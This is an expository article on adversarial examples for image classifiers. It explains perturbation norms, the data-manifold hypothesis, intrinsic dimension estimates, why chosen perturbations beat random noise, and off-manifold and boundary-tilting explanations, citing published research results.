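# Adversarial examples near the data manifold: why classifiers fail close to their training points and how such failures are searched for

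## What are adversarial examples and the data manifold?

An adversarial example is an input made by changing a correctly classified input very slightly, so that the classifier labels it wrongly even though the right answer has not changed. In the standard example, a classifier recognises a cat in a photograph, but labels it a truck after someone alters the pixel values by amounts too small to notice. Simpler tricks of this kind are older than deep learning. By 2004, spammers were getting mail past filters by adding innocuous words. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when researchers found that neural networks, which had just become the best image classifiers, failed this way on practically every image they tested.

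### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each picture is therefore a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and researchers usually scale its coordinates to run from 0 to 1. The classifier is a function f that takes a point x and returns one score for each class, and its label for x is the class with the highest score. The raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities.

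The scores change gradually as x moves, so somewhere on the way from a point labelled "cat" to a point labelled "dog" the top two scores tie. The points where such ties occur form the decision boundary. An adversarial example lies just across this boundary from the original input.

Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's parameters, x is the input and y is the true label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and changes the parameters to reduce the loss. We can also hold θ fixed and take the gradient with respect to x. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases.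 Moving the image in the direction of this gradient makes the classifier do worse on it, at least over very short distances, and most methods for finding adversarial examples use this gradient.

### The discovery

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. People working on computer vision had mostly taken for granted that a network which is right about a training image stays right in a small neighbourhood around it. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output l:

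$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it. They used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and adjusted the weight until the network labelled the resulting image l.

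The method worked on every network and image they tried. They showed a set of perturbed pictures, all of which AlexNet, which had set off the deep-learning boom a year earlier, classified as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, are the most relevant to failures near training points. One small network made no errors on its training images, but a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, on average, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors.

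The failures also carried over between separately trained networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves, trained networks on each, and perturbed test images to fool one network. After they scaled these perturbations up to 0.1, the images fooled a differently built network from the same half 98% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 43% of the time. Random noise of equal size produced error rates under 3%.

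### A definition, and two kinds of failure

Take an input x with true label y that the classifier gets right. An adversarial example is an input x + δ such that

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

while the true label of x + δ is still y. The change δ is the perturbation and ε is the limit on its size. No program can check the clause about the true label. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out, the definition rests on an assumption that small changes leave the true class alone. For tiny ε and clear photographs this seems safe. It plainly fails for large ε, since enough changes to the pixels will turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. (Some papers also drop the requirement that the classifier be right about x to begin with.)

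Any wrong class satisfies the condition above, and such a failure is called untargeted. A targeted failure must produce one chosen class t. With ten classes, the distance to the nearest wrong class is the smallest of nine distances, and the distance to a particular wrong class may be much larger. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported results separately for the easiest target, the hardest target and one picked at random.

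Whether targeted or untargeted adversarial examples matter more depends on the application. Someone defending a malware detector may care almost exclusively about malicious programs that it classifies as benign. Similarly, a system may have a bad class, an output it must never give to inputs resembling a chosen set of training examples. An untargeted failure near one of those examples shows that the classifier is fragile there, but not that a nearby input can produce the bad class.

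### How small is small?

The size of δ needs a measure, and two are in common use for images. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. It is round under ℓ2 and a cube with sides of length 2ε under ℓ∞. The difference in shape matters in high dimensions, because the cube's corners are far from its centre in ℓ2 distance.

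On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, about 0.031, so that each colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74.$$

The usual ℓ2 limit on the same images is 0.5. This allows a single colour value to change by 0.5, which is sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. If the change is spread evenly over all the values, each can change by only about 0.009, or a little over two steps. Neither ball contains the other, so a robustness figure means little without the norm and ε used to measure it.

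Neither norm tracks human vision well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can be an enormous change under ℓ∞, though nobody would notice it. Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar. Carlini and colleagues call the whole setting highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to test claims against and because a model that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

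### The data manifold

An image whose 3,072 values are all chosen at random looks like static. Photographs take up a very small part of the space of possible images, and researchers usually assume that they lie on or near a manifold, a smooth shape of much lower dimension than the space around it.

Imagine an infinitely thin, curved wire hanging in a room. You need three numbers to specify a position in the room, but only one, the distance from one end, to specify a position on the curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension is therefore 1. Its codimension, the dimension of the surrounding space minus its own, is 3 − 1 = 2. At any point on the curve, one direction runs along it and two independent directions lead away from it. A perturbation that moves a point along the curve is on-manifold, and one that moves it off the curve is off-manifold. For images, turning the object slightly might be on-manifold,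 while adding a faint pattern that no camera would produce would be off-manifold.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model data in this way, with one manifold per class. They then thicken each manifold into a tube by adding every point within ε of it. The tube around a curve in a room is three-dimensional, like the room, although the curve is one-dimensional. A robust classifier must classify every point in each tube correctly.

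How many dimensions do real images have? Nobody knows, and the number can only come from samples. One common method counts neighbours. If points lie on a curve, doubling the radius around one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours inside; on a surface it quadruples the number, and in n dimensions it multiplies it by 2ⁿ. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used an estimator built on this idea. If s₁, s₂, …, sₖ are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, in rising order, the estimated dimension at x is

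$$\frac{k-1}{\ln(s_k/s_1)+\ln(s_k/s_2)+\dots+\ln(s_k/s_{k-1})}$$

In high dimensions the nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. Combining these local estimates over whole datasets, Pope and colleagues got 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values, with the ranges reflecting different choices of k. These estimates put the codimension of CIFAR-10 above 3,000. They also tested the method on artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten, which gives the method some support.

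Estimates from other methods disagree, sometimes widely. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight estimators applied to the same 6,742 images of the digit 1 gave estimates from about 8 to about 85. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites figures of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, obtained from image generators that learn to remove noise. It also cites later work which found that an older neighbour-based method severely underestimates the dimension. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that the version they use, based on two nearest neighbours, gives estimates that are too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so their figure of about 20 for a CIFAR-10 class is a lower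 bound. Even 152 is small compared with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so low dimension looks like a reasonable working assumption, though the exact number is too uncertain to base an argument on.

The word "manifold" is used rather loosely here. A true manifold has the same dimension everywhere and no branches, and *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that most real data are low-dimensional but violate both conditions. Images of different classes may also lie on separate pieces with different dimensions, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence for this from several image datasets. Pope and colleagues mostly favour the hypothesis, but concede that one cannot be sure a given dataset resembles a sample from a manifold at all.

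### Measuring robustness and training for it

The minimum adversarial distortion of an input is the distance from it to its nearest adversarial example. Robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly throughout their ε-balls. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, connect the two in one formula. Write δ*(x) for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong about x, with length zero if it is wrong already. Then over a test set D,

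$$\rho^\star(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}\left[\|\delta^\star(x)\|_p>\varepsilon\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Plotting this against ε gives a falling curve. The curves of two models can cross, so the model that looks more robust at one ε may look less robust at another.

Both quantities usually take too much computation to find exactly, so people run attacks, which are programs that search for adversarial examples. A successful attack finds an adversarial example, though perhaps not the nearest one, so that example's distance from the original input is an upper bound on the minimum distortion. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is also an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack might succeed where earlier ones failed.

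Classifiers are much less accurate under attack than on unperturbed images. An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues examined scored 94.78% on unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images and 0% under attack at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 models listed there at the same limit. The best model reached 75.28%. It scored 93.6% on unperturbed images, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier.

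Most of these defences are forms of adversarial training, which means training on the worst perturbed inputs that a search can find around each training example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

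The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at that perturbed point. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over examples, in practice the training set. If the inner problem were solved exactly, a worst-case cross-entropy below log 2 (about 0.69) for an example would guarantee that the true class keeps more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so no allowed perturbation could change the label. In practice, a gradient-based search called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the maximum. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so a low loss at the point it finds does not guarantee that every allowed perturbation leaves the label unchanged.

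This leaves two questions. The first is why such inputs exist so close to points that the network classifies correctly. The proposed answers differ partly over whether the failures lie on or off the data manifold. The second is how to know, when a search finds no such inputs, that none exist. Checking every candidate is infeasible because, at the precision of an ordinary image file, the ball of radius 8/255 around a single CIFAR-10 picture can hold up to 17³⁰⁷² different images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

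## Why does a small chosen change succeed where random noise of the same size fails?

Szegedy and colleagues fooled a digit classifier with small chosen changes, but the same classifier made no errors under larger random noise. The standard explanation, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), starts with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

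### The linear argument

Take two classes and a score w·x, the sum of every pixel value times its weight. The label depends on whether the score is above or below some threshold. Adding a perturbation δ gives

$$w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta,$$

so δ matters only through w·δ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, an attacker who wants to raise the score should move every value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. This is δ = ε·sign(w), and it shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

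Suppose instead that we toss a coin for the sign of each change. The changes are just as large, but roughly half of them raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The total shift in the score has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂.

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, let every weight be 0.01 or −0.01, and let the score be 0.5 away from the threshold. With ε = 8/255,

$$\text{chosen: }\ \tfrac{8}{255}\times 3072\times 0.01\approx 0.96, \qquad \text{random: }\ \tfrac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\times 0.01\approx 0.017.$$

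The chosen change flips the label, and would still flip it at a size of a little over 4/255. For a random change to move the score by 0.5 and flip the label, about 2,333 of its 3,072 individual changes would have to go the right way. On average 1,536 do, with a standard deviation of about 28, so the random change would have to land 29 standard deviations from its mean. The chance of that is below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹.

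The ratio between the two shifts is √3072, or about 55, and it grows with the number of pixels. This figure assumes that the weights are equal in size. If one weight were much larger than all the others, random noise would move that weight's input in the right direction half the time, and the other inputs would hardly matter. Under an ℓ2 limit, the ratio doesn't depend on the weights. The attacker moves straight along w, while a random direction in n dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length along w.

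Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that moving in a random direction changes a linear classifier's label only after a distance on the order of √n times the minimum adversarial distortion, where n is the number of input dimensions. If an attacker can choose the best combination of m random directions, the factor falls to √(n/m). When m is 1% of the dimensions, about 31 for CIFAR-10, the attacker needs a change only ten times the minimum, so a perturbation can be mostly random and still be dangerous.

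A similar difference appears when a linear model predicts a number instead of a class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers Gaussian inputs and requires the model to be accurate under all but an arbitrarily small fraction of perturbations. The extra error from this requirement, compared with requiring only ordinary accuracy, vanishes as the dimension grows, but the extra error from requiring accuracy under every perturbation does not.

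### From errors in noise to distance from the boundary

Researchers more often use Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel value an independent random number with standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier, the error rate in such noise determines exactly how far away the decision boundary is. Only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this component is a normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If the boundary is at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. Solving for d gives the relation that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared with real networks:

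$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If a classifier with a flat boundary misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the boundary is about 0.23 from the image, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. A typical noise vector has length σ√n, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the nearest error is more than twenty times closer than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of about 0.17. For the boundary to lie beyond the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the classifier could misclassify no more than about three in ten million noisy copies at σ = 0.1.

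Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far they depart from the flat-boundary formula. For each test image, they found the σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay near the line the formula predicts, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from the line the most, and its errors were farther away than its performance in noise implied. The comparison is approximate because PGD gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error and the search went no farther than a distance of 1. Ford and colleagues conclude that these networks' adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from how often the networks fail in noise.

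Two of their results limit how far one can rely on the relation between error rate and distance. In noise of size 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one picture "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the poodle region is at distance 0.246, in good agreement with the 0.189 found by a targeted search. But an untargeted search found the class "indri", a kind of lemur, at distance 0.024. The error rate for one wrong class can thus predict the distance to that class well without indicating the distance to another, so a noise test for a bad class would have to count how often the network assigns that class to the noisy copies.

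The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small perturbations better than an ordinary network but classifies noisy images less accurately. At σ = 0.3 it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round pixels to black or white, which removes small changes in any direction and makes its response far from linear.

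### Classifiers that pass noise tests and still fail

What if a classifier makes practically no errors in noise? Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, begin with a single input at distance d from a flat boundary. They draw random perturbations uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius R around it, with R at least d, and prove that

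$$P(\text{the label changes})\le\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{d^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For n = 3,072, the right-hand side is about 10⁻⁷ when the noise is ten times larger than the smallest successful attack, and about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when it is five times larger.

They then ask whether inputs this close to the boundary are typical, using a model in which each class fills a ball of radius 1. The balls' centres lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at distance a from it. Even when a is so small that the balls nearly coincide, the classifier is rarely wrong in high dimensions, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. Almost every input is therefore about a from the boundary, on the correct side.

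With a = 0.1, n = 3,072 and inputs spread evenly through the balls, their bounds give the following:

- The classifier mislabels at most about one input in ten million.
- All but about one in ten million inputs can be pushed across the boundary by a perturbation of length 0.2.
- A random perturbation from a ball of radius 1, five times as large, leads to a wrong label at most about 2% of the time.

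In this model, the gradient of the loss points directly toward the boundary, so an attacker who can compute it does not need to search. Sutton and colleagues extend the results to other data distributions and to gently curved boundaries.

They also give a variant in which the gap disappears. Each class fills half a ball and the flat faces touch, so typical inputs get closer to the boundary as the dimension n grows, and the error rate under random noise does not fall to zero. A fixed margin protects against random noise because the noise's component towards the boundary shrinks like 1/√n, but it gives no such protection against an attacker who puts the whole perturbation into that component.

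Sutton and colleagues split three small image collections into pairs of classes and trained a network on each pair. They attacked every correctly classified image by moving along its loss gradient until the label changed. For each successful attack, they drew 2,000 random perturbations of the same image from balls with radii of 2, 5 and 10 times the attack's length. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. The random columns below give the share of successfully attacked images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations also changed the label. In the first three rows, these shares are medians over several class pairs.

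| Test images | Values per image | Attack succeeds | Random, 2× | Random, 5× | Random, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

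At twice the attack length, 2,000 random tries failed on nearly every image. At ten times the length, random noise had far fewer successes on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The theory predicts this because ImageNet has about fifty times as many dimensions, although the networks and tasks differ in other ways too.

The 40.57% for CIFAR-10 is far above the flat-boundary bound, under which each try has a one in ten million chance and 2,000 tries should succeed on about one image in 5,000. The boundaries may curve towards the image. The true distance to the boundary may also be shorter than the attack's length, which is only an upper bound because the attack tried one direction per image. If the boundary were flat and lay at 60% of that length, about four random tries in 10,000 would succeed, and at least one of 2,000 tries would succeed more often than not. The experiment doesn't distinguish between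 these explanations.

### Does linearity explain the failures?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples, and that deep networks have them because they are too linear. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the shift from a chosen perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score it has to overcome. To show this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, and the changes were equally visible.

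They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. In their toy images, the left half is random static, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights all 5,000 pixels of the right half about equally. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would also see the result as halfway between the classes.

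I think this objection succeeds against the claim that linearity is sufficient, but not against the comparison with noise. In the toy problem, coin-toss noise on the right half still moves the score about 70 times less than a chosen change of the same size. The toy problem lacks a small margin. The worked example above assumed a margin of 0.5, although scores with those weights can span a range of about 31, and high dimension did not require the margin to be so small. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, boundary tilting, addresses why trained boundaries come so close to the data. They also point out that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on ImageNet are invisible and look like noise.

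There is fairly good evidence that the gradient at an image is often a useful guide to where the boundary is, even though deep networks are linear only locally. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient. This step is the worst case for a linear model, but only approximates the worst case for a deep network. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a linear classifier separating 3s from 7s, and gave an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces. The maxout network's scores also changed almost linearly when they varied the step size over a wide range in the same direction.

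"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares a maxout network with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is strongly nonlinear because its output fades with distance from stored templates. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network.

Fawzi and colleagues' √n result holds if the decision boundary curves gently enough. For a random direction, they require that a ball with a radius of at least 5n times the distance from the image to the boundary fit against the boundary on either side. This condition is severe, since for CIFAR-10 the radius must be more than 15,000 times that distance. Their estimates were nevertheless very accurate for the deep networks they tested, which suggests that the boundaries are rather flat in practice.

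### Training and testing with noise

If random noise rarely points in a direction that causes errors, training on it should do little to prevent those errors. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and its error rate under attack was 86.2%, hardly better than the 89.4% without noise. Training on perturbations computed from the gradient reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Sutton and colleagues likewise found that adding noise during training had little effect on how many CIFAR-10 images they could attack successfully, and that large noise reduced accuracy.

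Others had more success with noise training. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moved the boundary away from the images, though by less than adversarial training did. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, report around 90% fewer adversarial errors on an artificial visual task. They had approximately unlimited training data, which may explain much of the difference. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues trained a network in noise of size 0.15 and got 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images, but only 77.5% on noisy test images. The half-space relation implies that a 22.5% error rate puts the boundary very close to the test images.

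Testing with noise has a similar weakness. If a network correctly classifies 10,000 noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a flat boundary, that means a distance of at least 0.34. Ruling out a flat boundary within 0.5 would take about ten million copies. Testing with larger noise takes far fewer, because at σ = 0.25 a flat boundary 0.5 away would cause errors in 2.3% of copies. But the inference then depends on the boundary staying flat over a much larger region.

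If the decision boundary isn't flat, random sampling can miss errors that begin right beside the image. For example, suppose the network misclassifies every input in a ball of radius 0.25 that fits between a CIFAR-10 image and the edge of the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around it. The smaller ball would occupy 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the larger ball's volume, so a random sample from the larger ball would land in it about once in 10⁹²⁵ tries.

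## Why are classifiers weak in directions that leave the data manifold?

A chosen perturbation succeeds because its whole length goes in the direction that leads to the boundary, but this does not explain why trained boundaries lie so close to the data. One family of explanations starts from the fact that the training examples all lie on or near the data manifold. The training loss depends only on the classifier's scores at those examples, so training has little effect on how the scores change as an input moves off the manifold. The scores there depend largely on the initial weights and the architecture. By Pope and colleagues' estimates, more than 99% of the independent directions at a CIFAR-10 image lead off the manifold.

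### Weights that training never changes

The effect is easiest to derive for a linear classifier with score w·x. The loss on a training example xᵢ depends on w only through w·xᵢ, so by the chain rule the gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_w L=\sum_i c_i\,x_i,$$

where cᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the i-th score. Every gradient step therefore adds a combination of training inputs to w. Split w into a part that lies in the span of the training inputs and a part orthogonal to all of them. No step ever changes the orthogonal part, which keeps its initial value. It also has no effect on any training score, so the training error gives no sign that it is there.

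Suppose that 10,000 coordinates are zero in every training input, and that the weights on them start at 0.1 and stay there. This untouched part of w has length √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10. Suppose also that the trained part has length 3. An input at distance 1 from the boundary, measured along the data, then has a score 3 from the threshold. Moving the input off the data in the direction of the untouched weights changes its score by 10 per unit of distance, so the label flips after 3/10 = 0.3. This changes each of the 10,000 coordinates by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an image file.

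If the untouched weights had started at 0.01, their length would be 1 and the distance to the boundary across the data would be 3. The boundary would then be farther away across the data than along it, even though both classifiers give every training input the same score.

Real images lie fairly close to a small subspace, though not exactly in it. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that the 216 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most account for 95% of the variance. The other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5%. The gradient in those directions is small but not zero, so the weights change slowly along them during training.

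### The theorem for two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this result for the network

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\max(w_i\cdot x,\,0),$$

which has m hidden neurons and whose label is the sign of N(x). Each wᵢ starts as a random vector with variance 1/d in each of its d coordinates. Each uᵢ stays at its initial value of 1/√m or −1/√m, and gradient descent trains only the wᵢ. The data lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ, so ℓ is the codimension. The gradient for each wᵢ is again a combination of training inputs, so the part of wᵢ orthogonal to the subspace never changes.

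For any input x₀ in the data subspace, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the initial weights, the gradient of N at x₀ has a component orthogonal to the subspace of length at least √(kℓ/2md), where k is the number of neurons active at x₀ (those with wᵢ·x₀ ≥ 0). If half the neurons are active and the codimension is 2,856 out of 3,072, this lower bound is about 0.48.

A steep gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a perturbation z, orthogonal to the data, that raises the input to every neuron favouring the other label and does not raise the input to any neuron favouring the current one. Their proof needs ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). Then, with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + d^(−1/2)), z changes the label and

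$$\|z\|\le 8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where k′ counts the active neurons that favour the other label. Apart from its sign and length, z is the same for every input in the subspace.

If k′/m and ℓ/d stay constant as d grows, the bound on the perturbation's size is proportional to the score N(x₀). Training practically stops once the hardest examples reach scores of about log²d, because the gradient of the loss becomes negligible. An image's length grows like √d, so for those examples the perturbation becomes small relative to the image as d grows.

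This result concerns growth rates and guarantees little at realistic sizes. With 3,072 input dimensions, the condition on ℓ allows at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their method of proof. For a score of 1, with a quarter of the neurons active and favouring the other label, the bound on ‖z‖ is about 47, while a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of 28.

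The theory also suggests two remedies. One is to use smaller initial weights, because the orthogonal gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m) when the initial weights have standard deviation β. The other is ℓ2 regularisation, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, so that each step of size η multiplies the otherwise untouched weights by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 50,000 steps shrink them to about 8% of their initial size.

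To test the effect of initialisation, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. They divided the first layer's initial weights by larger and larger factors and attacked 200 points with PGD. With smaller initial weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks orthogonal to the data subspace needed larger perturbations to succeed, while attacks confined to the subspace hardly changed. The pattern was the same for points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions. This is fairly direct evidence that weights left over from initialisation cause some off-manifold failures.

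This evidence concerns flat data, however. Data points along a curved wire can span all three dimensions of a room, in which case training can change every part of w. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin consider data that vary slightly in some directions, and training does change the weights in those directions. They compare other linear classifiers with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one class average to the other. The deviation angle is the angle between this vector and another linear classifier's weight vector. If that classifier's boundary passes through the midpoint between the class averages, its distance from each average is proportional to the cosine of the deviation angle, so at nearly 90° the boundary almost touches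 both averages.

A boundary can tilt a long way with little effect on accuracy. Suppose the data are Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 in one direction and s in another. Swinging the weight vector towards the low-variance direction, from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂, changes the labels of the following share of the data:

$$\frac1\pi\Big[\arctan(s\tan\theta_2)-\arctan(s\tan\theta_1)\Big]$$

For s = 0.001, a swing from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary 6.3 times closer to a typical input. A swing to 89° would change 1.8% of the labels and bring the boundary 57 times closer. The classifier with 10,000 untouched coordinates is also tilted, with an angle of about 73° between its weight vector and the data.

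In the subspace argument, the tilt is left over from initialisation, whereas Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilts to overfitting. A classifier can get its last few training examples right by using their differences in low-variance directions, but it needs large weights because those differences are small. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, support vector machines (linear classifiers that seek a wide margin) had strong adversarial examples when weakly regularised and approached the nearest-centroid classifier when very strongly regularised.

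On this view, only some adversarial examples can be avoided without losing accuracy. If a linear classifier's boundary is tilted more than the highest accuracy requires, another linear classifier is at least as accurate and has weaker adversarial examples. But the most accurate boundary may also be tilted, and then reducing the tilt lowers accuracy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works partly by reducing tilt. This would explain the paper's finding that training against stronger attacks leaves adversarial examples closer to the image manifold.

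### Codimension and the tube around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute adversarial examples to high codimension, because every extra direction off the manifold is another direction in which a classifier can go wrong. They also show that high codimension does not harm every classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. If all the training examples lie in one flat subspace, moving an input a distance t perpendicular to it adds t² to the squared distance from every example, so the closest example stays the closest however far the input moves.

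Their sampling theorem covers curved manifolds too. Let r be the distance from the class manifolds to the surface midway between them, so that different classes are at least 2r apart. Suppose every point on the manifolds is within δ of a training example of its class. We want correct labels throughout the tube of radius ε, where ε is less than r. Any point in the tube is at most ε + δ from some training example of its own class and at least 2r − ε from every other class. The nearest neighbour therefore has the right label if

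$$\varepsilon+\delta<2r-\varepsilon,\quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta<2(r-\varepsilon).$$

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with an idealised form of adversarial training, which produces a classifier that is correct within distance r of each training example but may give any label elsewhere. A point in the tube is safe only if it lies within r of a training example, which requires δ ≤ r − ε. Covering a k-dimensional manifold at half the spacing takes about 2ᵏ times as many examples. For two parallel flat pieces of dimension k, they prove that the idealised learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as nearest neighbours, which is about a thousand times as many for k = 20.

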